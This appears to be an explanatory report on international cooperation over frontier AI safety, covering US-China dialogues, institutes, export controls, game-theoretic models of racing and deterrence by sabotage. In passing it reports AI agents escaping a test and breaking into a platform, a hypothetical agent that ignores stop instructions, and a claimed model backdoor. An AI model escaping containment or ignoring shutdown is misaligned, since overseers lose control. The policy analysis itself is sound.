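# International cooperation on frontier AI safety and the role of research institutes

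## What cooperation on frontier AI safety is, and who takes part

International cooperation on frontier AI safety is the joint effort of governments, researchers and companies in different countries to reduce the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Mostly, experts meet and write statements, institutes test the same model and compare results, and officials arrange whom to call when something goes wrong. Occasionally, leaders sign a text. Meanwhile, the two leading countries, the United States and China, are competing to build the same technology.

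Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the agents built on them. An agent is a system that plans and carries out a multi-step task, using software tools and little human help. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for a model's size or its compute, the processing used to train it. This definition stays current as models improve, but it would be hard to use as a legal trigger, which is one reason people who draft binding rules tend to use a compute threshold instead.

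### Why the risks cross borders

A government can regulate companies on its own territory, but it can do much less about AI systems built abroad, which can expose it to four dangers.

People of modest skill can misuse a capable model to do what used to take an expert. Governments worry most about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of drug discovery models, which can also propose new biochemical weapons. The attacker, the model's developer and the victim may well be in three different countries. Some governments already budget for this risk. In October 2026, the British government promised £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

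Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot easily stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A commentary from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing cites the incident as a reason for China and the United States to keep talking. Such accidents can spread across borders, so governments have reason to care whether developers in other countries are careful. Guest and Williams add that a careless developer becomes more likely as more developers are able to build such systems. However, the evidence for catastrophic risk is weaker than the evidence for misuse. Qiao and colleagues find that fraud and other criminal uses already cause harm, while the case for catastrophic risk rests mainly on capability tests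 and expert judgement.

Military escalation is different because the danger arises between two governments. If armed forces let AI systems pick targets or advise commanders, a misreading or a very fast automatic response on one side can look to the other like a deliberate attack, with little time to check. Qiao and colleagues call military uses an important part of the subject but leave them out of their report, so a reader of the civilian safety literature can easily miss them. National leaders have also taken up the matter. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of a meeting in Shenzhen that November. His wording leaves the scope unclear, because he spoke of humans taking part in "any military decisions" and a moment later only of "major military actions".

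Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A developer can cut off a dangerous user while the model runs only on its own servers, but not after it has published the weights, and anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards. A country that allows a release is therefore in effect deciding for every other country as well.

A leading state also can't count on keeping a capability to itself for long. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li takes the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek in January 2025 as proof that neither country can hold a lasting monopoly. Li claims that DeepSeek matched the Western frontier, but the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, a finding listed in the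 references of *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). A seven-month gap is not parity, but it is short enough that Li's conclusion still holds.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks into "tracks" by who speaks and in what capacity. Track one is official talks between governments. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced one example, the dialogue on AI that China and the United States agreed to set up during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026. Track two is unofficial talks between experts and former officials who cannot commit their governments. Track 1.5 mixes serving officials, usually attending in a personal capacity, with outside experts. Guest and Williams class track 1.5 as unofficial too, so what officials say there does not bind their ministries.

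The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's CISS have held a track two dialogue on AI since October 2019, the longest-running between the United States and China. Its most tangible product after twelve rounds is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading AI scientists from China and the West.

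A dialogue's track number does not indicate how much influence it has. Li points out in China Focus that the scientists at the International Dialogues also advise their own governments, so an idea can pass from unofficial talks to a minister without anyone having promised anything.

### What each form of agreement binds a state to

A declaration is a text that governments endorse together. It creates no legal duty, and its force comes from how awkward it is for a government to be seen ignoring it. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, held in England in November 2023. Sixty-one countries and blocs signed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

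A memorandum between institutes is narrower and more practical. Two agencies agree to share methods, information or staff, as Britain and the United States did in April 2024 for their new AI safety institutes. The memorandum commits them to try to do so. It doesn't need a vote in a legislature, and the next minister can let it lapse.

A network extends this kind of working arrangement to a group, whose members agree on common methods and run tests together but still make their own decisions. The main example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

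A dialogue commits a state to little beyond attending. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the key sentences that each government published in September 2026. Both passages create a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", which the US administration has used since that month to mean all AI, rather than AI that surpasses humans. The Chinese State Council calls it AI. Neither passage requires anyone to change how they build or test models.

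A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, and it can give an outside body the right to inspect. The usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out counterparts for AI, including an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement that would track AI chips. It also concedes that the world will not adopt such a regime at once, given that the IAEA and the NPT are 67 and 56 years old. By December 2026 no treaty limited the training or release of frontier models.

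The legal form of cooperation is a poor guide to its practical effect, however. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an intergovernmental agreement in Shanghai that founds the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI development. Yet a single voluntary test before release may well change more about a particular model than this agreement does.

### Three kinds of institute

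People use "AI institute" for bodies that differ in who pays them and in what they can do.

An AI safety institute in the strict sense is a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and gets access to leading models before the public does. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the government promised it a further £120 million in October 2026, as part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

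The American and British institutes both used to have "safety" in their names. Li interprets the renaming as a real shift in focus from risks that countries share to advantages that they guard. There is other evidence of such a shift on the American side. The British renaming is weaker evidence, since the institute still lists alignment (whether systems behave as intended) and control among its research areas.

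Independent research and convening bodies have no official powers, but private funding lets them continue their work when relations between governments worsen. For example, Brookings holds a dialogue with Tsinghua University funded by the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, neither of which is part of the US or Chinese government. The Safe AI Forum, based in the United States, convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to China Focus, philanthropic foundations such as Open Philanthropy fund most unofficial work of this kind. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing founded by Brian Tse, is similar but less clearly independent. It has written research with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, but in 2025 it was also the official governance adviser to the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

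Think tanks tied to governments also take part. Two Chinese examples, both state bodies under China's industry ministry, are the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Their closeness to officials gets their work read, but it also makes people abroad trust them less. Li writes that a Western researcher who co-writes a paper with someone from such a body has to wonder whether the colleague's position is independent analysis or the state's. Li also describes American think tanks that depend on government contracts and defence-adjacent donors and that dominate AI policy in Washington. This is a sweeping charge, and Li names no organisation.

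China's counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, is hard to classify. Launched in February 2025, it brings together Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT and CCID. Researchers at Carnegie have called it a "loose coalition". A foreign agency that wanted to sign a memorandum with the network would first have to find out which members could carry it out.

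### The main participants

The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has grown wary of multilateral rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States has been more open to talks with its rival China. Li doubted that the two countries would agree on any AI framework during the Trump administration, but CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that their leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. The September agreement followed.

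China, whose developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, prefers to work through the UN and organisations it has created, most clearly the World AI Cooperation Organization. Asia Times counts 28 nations in the partnerships China made in Shanghai, most of them from the Global South.

The United Kingdom has no developer on the scale of the largest American companies and has established its role by hosting meetings and testing models. The EU is the only participant in this list that can legislate for 27 countries at once. The obligations for general-purpose models under its AI Act have applied since August 2025. Singapore is valuable because both the United States and China accept it as a venue. A conference there in April 2025 produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries.

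The UN matters most to states that have no frontier developer and would otherwise be left out. It now has a scientific panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva. Many national governments still lack the systems needed for cooperation. Qiao and colleagues compared 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

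Developers also take part, although they do not sign agreements between states. They hold the models and the records of the models' behaviour, so early testing largely depends on their consent. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies made voluntary commitments on risk assessment and on the capability levels that would require stronger safeguards, and a Chinese industry alliance has organised a similar pledge. Some developers also join research, as DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) announced.

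| Date | Framework | Members | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Political declaration |
| Apr 2024 | Memorandum on testing advanced models | UK and US, for their institutes | Not legally binding |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks on AI | US and China | Dialogue; no obligations |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Leading developers | Voluntary company pledges |
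| Nov 2024 | The Network | Institutes of nine countries and the EU at the start | Working arrangement; not binding |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | 61 countries and blocs, without the US and UK | Political declaration |
| Aug 2025 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN member states | General Assembly resolution; sets up bodies, no duties on models |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Endorsing states and international organisations | Political declaration |
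| May 2026 | Beijing agreement to launch an AI dialogue | US and China | Political agreement |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | Intergovernmental agreement founding an organisation |
| Sept 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | US and China | Political agreement |
| Nov 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on humans in military AI decisions | US and China | Political understanding, as the US Treasury secretary described it |

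## Why competing states might cooperate and what holds them back

Rival states give up little by sharing information about hazards. If a Chinese laboratory discovers that a common type of AI agent ignores instructions to stop, and warns an American one, both countries are safer and neither loses ground. States risk more by exercising restraint, because one that delays a training run or keeps a model off the market falls behind if its rival does neither.

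Cooperation that doesn't require restraint still has drawbacks, though they are small compared with those of restraint. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants the US and Chinese governments to compare how they organise red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave. But he would withhold the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data and any specialist biological knowledge that they feed into models. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that preparing for an AI emergency benefits everyone while the burden falls on whoever prepares, so each party is inclined to wait for somebody else.

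### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show what restraint requires. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without seeing the other's decision. The numbers below are invented and measure how much each state values each outcome.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma (A, B) | Stag hunt (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
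| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A races, B restrains | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| A restrains, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It scores 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other races. So both race and score 1 each, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. A promise alone doesn't help, since each state would gain by breaking it.

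Detection makes cheating less attractive. Suppose both states have promised restraint and one cheats. The other detects this with probability p and starts racing too, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 4 to 1. The cheater can then expect 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, while keeping the promise yields 3. Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating when p is at least 1/3. That threshold is low, but it rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9, p would have to be at least 3/4.

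The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Here racing alone is worth only 3, compared with 4 for mutual restraint, because a lone winner still faces the danger of a hurried system. Neither state therefore wants to cheat on a partner that restrains, but restraining alone is still worth 0. If a state thinks that the other will restrain with probability q, restraint is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, so restraint is the better choice when q is above 1/2. Fear of being left behind raises that threshold. If restraining alone were worth −4 instead of 0, each state would have to be more than 5/6 sure that the other would restrain.

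### Which game the United States and China are playing

Whether competing states cooperate depends on how the prize for coming first compares with the danger they share. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives a formula for this comparison. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Suppose A is the value of reaching AGI first, B is the value of coming second, x is the chance (below one half) that a careful state still beats a hurried one, and c is the harm to both states from the risks that hurrying creates. The states face a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game like the stag hunt when it is smaller. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the expression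 equals 2. States that put c at 1 are then in a prisoner's dilemma, while those that put it at 3 are in a coordination game, where each has reason to cooperate if it is confident the other will.

In this model, both states face the danger c if either one hurries. A state that expects its rival to hurry will therefore always hurry too, however great the danger, because holding back would not avoid it and would only lower the state's own chance of winning.

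*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, focuses instead on the probability of catastrophe. If the benefit of winning is W and the harm from catastrophe is D, building superintelligence alone stops being attractive once that probability exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 per cent when catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent when it is 99 times as bad. The post correctly notes that the pain of losing the race does not affect the threshold. But that pain does affect how much trust the states need, as the increase from 1/2 to 5/6 shows, so fear of losing can still prevent an agreement that both sides would prefer.

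So leaders' beliefs about the danger matter a great deal, and American leaders disagree. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 and that Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development. That month, President Trump played down the need to slow and told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The company heads seem more inclined than the president to view the situation as a stag hunt. Xi Jinping has publicly insisted on human control of AI, but it is unclear how he would weigh that against a lead in AI.

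States also choose more than once, so each can punish cheating by racing in the next round. But the arrival of AGI ends the game. In the repeated version by Abraham and colleagues, states tempted to cheat can hold back if AGI is probably far off and cooperation brings greater benefits in the meantime, because those benefits have time to add up. Where the prize outweighs the danger, cooperation should get harder as both sides come to think that AGI is near. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, is more pessimistic. Its basic game ends in mutual sabotage, and repetition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that threaten both countries' survival.

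Abraham and colleagues note that these models leave out private firms, other states, unequal stakes, governments that read the same evidence differently, and the possible advantage of coming second and copying. They also mention signs that the United States cares more about building frontier models and China more about spreading them through its economy. If so, the two countries have somewhat different goals, and models that give "winning" a single value exaggerate the conflict. In practice, restraint can also be partial, since a government can delay one dangerous capability and race on the rest.

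### What makes trust difficult

Neither government knows for certain who leads or by how much. Public tests can measure only released models, and companies keep stronger ones to themselves. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the American frontier. A government that thinks it is ahead fears giving away its advantage, while one that thinks it is behind fears that a freeze would make its position permanent. Either government would also be reluctant to stop if it expected to pull ahead soon.

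Uncertainty about where the danger begins can also discourage states from cooperating. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players must jointly contribute enough to avert a disaster. When they are unsure how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Volunteers in an experiment are not governments, but the comparison is fair because no one can say which level of capability would make an AI model catastrophic.

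Secrecy makes cheating less likely to be detected, and the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma depends on that likelihood. The chance of detection varies with what a state is hiding. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that the largest data centres are so big and give off so much heat that a state can't easily put them underground. A better training method needs no new building, so catching a cheat one time in three may be easy for a construction programme and hopeless for an algorithm. Verification, the checking of compliance, has to cope with both. Secrecy also keeps experts apart. Xiao, deputy director of CISS, writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and need to be able to talk without fearing that it will affect their future travel.

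Safety research can also make a model more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, began partly as safety research and then helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats good risk management more broadly as a source of national advantage, since a country's long-run gain from AI is its benefits minus the harm from accidents. This gives each state a selfish reason to be careful but also a reason not to help its rival do the same, which is why choosing topics for talks takes so much thought.

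Differences in vocabulary can also hinder cooperation. Xiao quotes Xi's call in Shanghai in July 2026 to ensure that AI is "secure and controllable". To a Western safety researcher, a controllable system is one that its operators can correct or switch off. In China, the National Security Law of 2015 applies the phrase to core information technology, and officials use it for equipment that no foreign supplier can cut off or tamper with. Both governments could sign a statement calling for controllable AI while one had shutdown mechanisms in mind and the other had domestic chips. The name of the subject is also unsettled. The White House said that both sides would use "super intelligence", according to ABC News, but the State Council's text did not.

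Finally, either side may doubt that the other's promises will outlast the leaders who made them. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Chinese government had no reason to regret this reversal, but it would be unwise to give up anything lasting in exchange for a concession that the next president can withdraw.

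### Chips, distillation and the charge of containment

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. According to Morrison Foerster, a law firm, the controls are part of an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, civilian as well as military. The Trump administration partly changed course in December 2025, when the president announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, summarise the official case as being that sales would increase the market share of American chip-makers and still preserve the American lead in hardware. They would instead judge exports by whether total American compute stays ahead.

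In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centres abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule aims to close that route. The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the rule's measure of computing power, or roughly 760 H200 chips. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. Citing the risk of diversion to China, the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

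Americans who favour strict export controls worry about the consequences of easing them. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that the administration relaxed its technology policy after China restricted exports of rare earths, and may have given up long-term advantage for short-term calm. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a reposted comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) adds that they push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, which is what Beijing wants. These claims are compatible, because controls can slow Chinese developers for some years while also speeding the growth of a Chinese chip industry that will eventually make the controls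 pointless.

Chinese officials call the controls containment. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman described the November rule as "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Officials who see the controls this way could easily suspect that American talk of AI safety serves the same purpose. Xiao argues more mildly that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's frontier AI itself as a strategic threat.

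This charge is partly right, since the Bureau openly lists American technology leadership among its objectives. But that objective doesn't make the danger a pretext. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. There is suspicion on both sides. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

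A newer dispute concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies use proxy services to get around geographic restrictions and spread their requests over many accounts and providers to avoid notice. They believe the Chinese government probably knew. They concede that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already proposed sanctioning Chinese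 AI companies, and Xiao says China's commerce ministry had criticised that proposal as a double standard and "AI hegemonism".

If distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, as the agencies assert, those companies depend on American progress and the true gap is wider than it appears from test scores. If it is only a shortcut, blocking it will change little. Either way, the dispute harms safety. The agencies say that the companies try to extract models' written reasoning, and an American developer that hides this reasoning in response also hides it from outside safety researchers.

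### "Chips for safety"

One proposal would link the two disputes, with the United States easing its chip controls in exchange for China committing to stronger safety measures. The elements of such a trade were present at the two governments' first talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Singer recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted.

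Such a deal would give each side something it wants. Singer nevertheless says that the United States should reject any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He gives little argument for this, but the case is not hard to make. China would keep the chips once Nvidia had delivered them, but it could break its safety promises or let them lapse without anyone outside the country noticing. More compute would also help Chinese developers build the systems that worry the Americans. And China has its own reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe, so it might take the same safety measures without a deal.

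China may also now be willing to concede less in exchange for US chips. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides did not discuss chip controls at the Beijing summit in May 2026, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's drive for self-sufficiency. The angry response to the November rule shows that Beijing still cares about access to the chips, but perhaps not enough to accept limits on its own models in return.

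Xiao asks for much less, only that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Even this request went unmet. The September summit had scheduled a follow-up exchange on AI for November, and the remote-access rule came out in the middle of that month.

### Keeping a lead as protection

Many Americans think the safest course is to stay ahead. They argue that a country with a comfortable lead can pause to test a dangerous model without being overtaken. The leader can also set standards and build defences before others have the means to attack. Amodei relied on part of this reasoning even as he announced his slowdown, warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk".

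One reply is that leads don't last. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that weapons technology has always spread quickly to those able to build it, that AI will spread faster still, and that the competition has no end point. Another is that a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to proceed more cautiously, and each month used that way shortens the lead. If the gap is about seven months, as Epoch AI estimated, the leader can give up roughly seven months at most before its lead is gone.

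Those who put gaining a lead first can answer that the next lead may differ from earlier ones. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state with fully automated AI research could get so far ahead within months or years that its rivals could not catch up. But they do not conclude that the United States should race, because if such a lead would give one state complete dominance, its rivals would have strong reason to stop it by force.

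### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. States would make clear that they will sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence under one country's control. They would start with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would attempt such a project. To keep the threat stable, governments would agree on which activities count as provocations and let each other check on their projects.

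Unlike nuclear deterrence, this scheme does not depend on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the project succeeds. Critics have found several weaknesses in it all the same. Hendrycks and Khoja take up the main ones:

- Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so the threat may not deter. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage, and the expense of guarding against it, would at least slow the project down.
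- David Abecassis argues that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. They reply that most projections give it months or years.
- Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a state only months ahead could gain a decisive advantage at all. They reply that automated research would allow the leader to jump ahead.

The most serious difficulty is seeing what a rival is doing, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses. The LessWrong post *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* also warns of miscalculation and finds no stable equilibrium in the deterrence scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence could provoke an attack, but say that any race to superintelligence carries this risk.

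Judging by the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, they seem to give up too much here. If sabotage cuts a detected cheat's payoff from 1 to 0, the detection rate needed to make restraint the better choice falls only from 1/3 to 1/4. Sabotage also exposes states that have kept their promise to attack by mistake. With a detection rate of 1/3, cheating becomes the better choice once rivals wrongly sabotage more than one honest state in nine. A harsher penalty is thus a poor substitute for good information, and the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues attach to their scheme may do more for stability than the threat of sabotage.

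Other RAND researchers would rather make losing the race less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for building up resilience, so that a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough. In the stag hunt, if resilience raised the payoff of restraining alone from 0 to 1, a state would never do worse by restraining than by racing, so it would no longer need to trust its rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, states would still be tempted to cheat and would still need ways to detect cheating.

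## Choosing subjects that rivals can discuss without helping each other compete

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries feared an accidental war, and American officials could explain the early devices without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this as a case in which a leading state helped a rival for its own benefit.

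But the United States did not share the devices with Pakistan. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it had better control of them. RAND sees a similar danger in AI, since armed forces that find their AI systems more reliable are likely to use them in riskier places.

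Interpretability research, like reinforcement learning from human feedback, is safety research that has also made models more capable. Researchers study what happens inside a model, largely so that developers can check whether it is safe. RAND notes that in a few cases interpretability discoveries have inspired more efficient designs, which are no safer but are useful to developers who are short of chips, including those in China.

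### Screening a subject

Bucknall and colleagues check each proposed area of joint research for four risks:

- The research could advance the global frontier, giving everyone more capable and possibly more harmful AI.
- It could help the rival catch up, either through its results or through access to people and resources.
- It could expose sensitive information about other technology. Researchers who want to estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack would do to a country's networks, for example, need to know those networks in detail.
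- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Advancing the frontier and helping a rival catch up are separate risks. When both sides share a discovery, the frontier advances but the same side still leads. A leader can also help its rival catch up without advancing the frontier, by explaining a technique it already uses.

Guest and Williams add that talks, and even the choice of subject, can reveal how capable a country's AI is. If one delegation keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons, the other may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its counterpart's models have improved in biology. Participants can reduce this risk by discussing only published research, but they then lose the most useful evidence, which often comes from unreleased models.

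Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research as follows:

| Research area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
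| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They rank as the safest area because their drafters mostly write down what both sides already know. The remaining danger is political, since states and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own industries.

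Verification researchers look for ways to confirm claims, such as how much compute a developer used to train a model. Rivals can agree in advance what they will check. Members of the Open Skies Treaty, for example, allowed surveillance flights over their territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security systems, and a state that helped to design a checking tool could build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

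Evaluations are riskier because testers must draw out a model's full abilities to learn how much harm it could do, and their methods for doing so can help a rival. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their reasoning models. RAND adds that developers could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Shared infrastructure poses a similar problem because computers bought for safety experiments can also be used to train harmful systems.

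These ratings are expert judgements, and they leave out benefits, so a protocol too vague to change anything would still rate well. The risks also vary widely within each area. A joint test of whether models produce biased answers reveals little, while research on verification devices for chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips. Bucknall and colleagues therefore do not rule out work on evaluations or infrastructure.

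RAND is more cautious and suggests avoiding technical cooperation in favour of subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might even learn from China about reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations as of January 2025 required some form of it. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers may discover most American techniques anyway, but argues that a delay of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up.

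### Where the two countries' documents agree

A safe subject is of little use unless both sides care about it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They collected the documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or form of governance each discussed. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and resolved differences between their judgments by discussion.

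| Overlap | Risks | Forms of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
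| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and compute; liability; pilot schemes |

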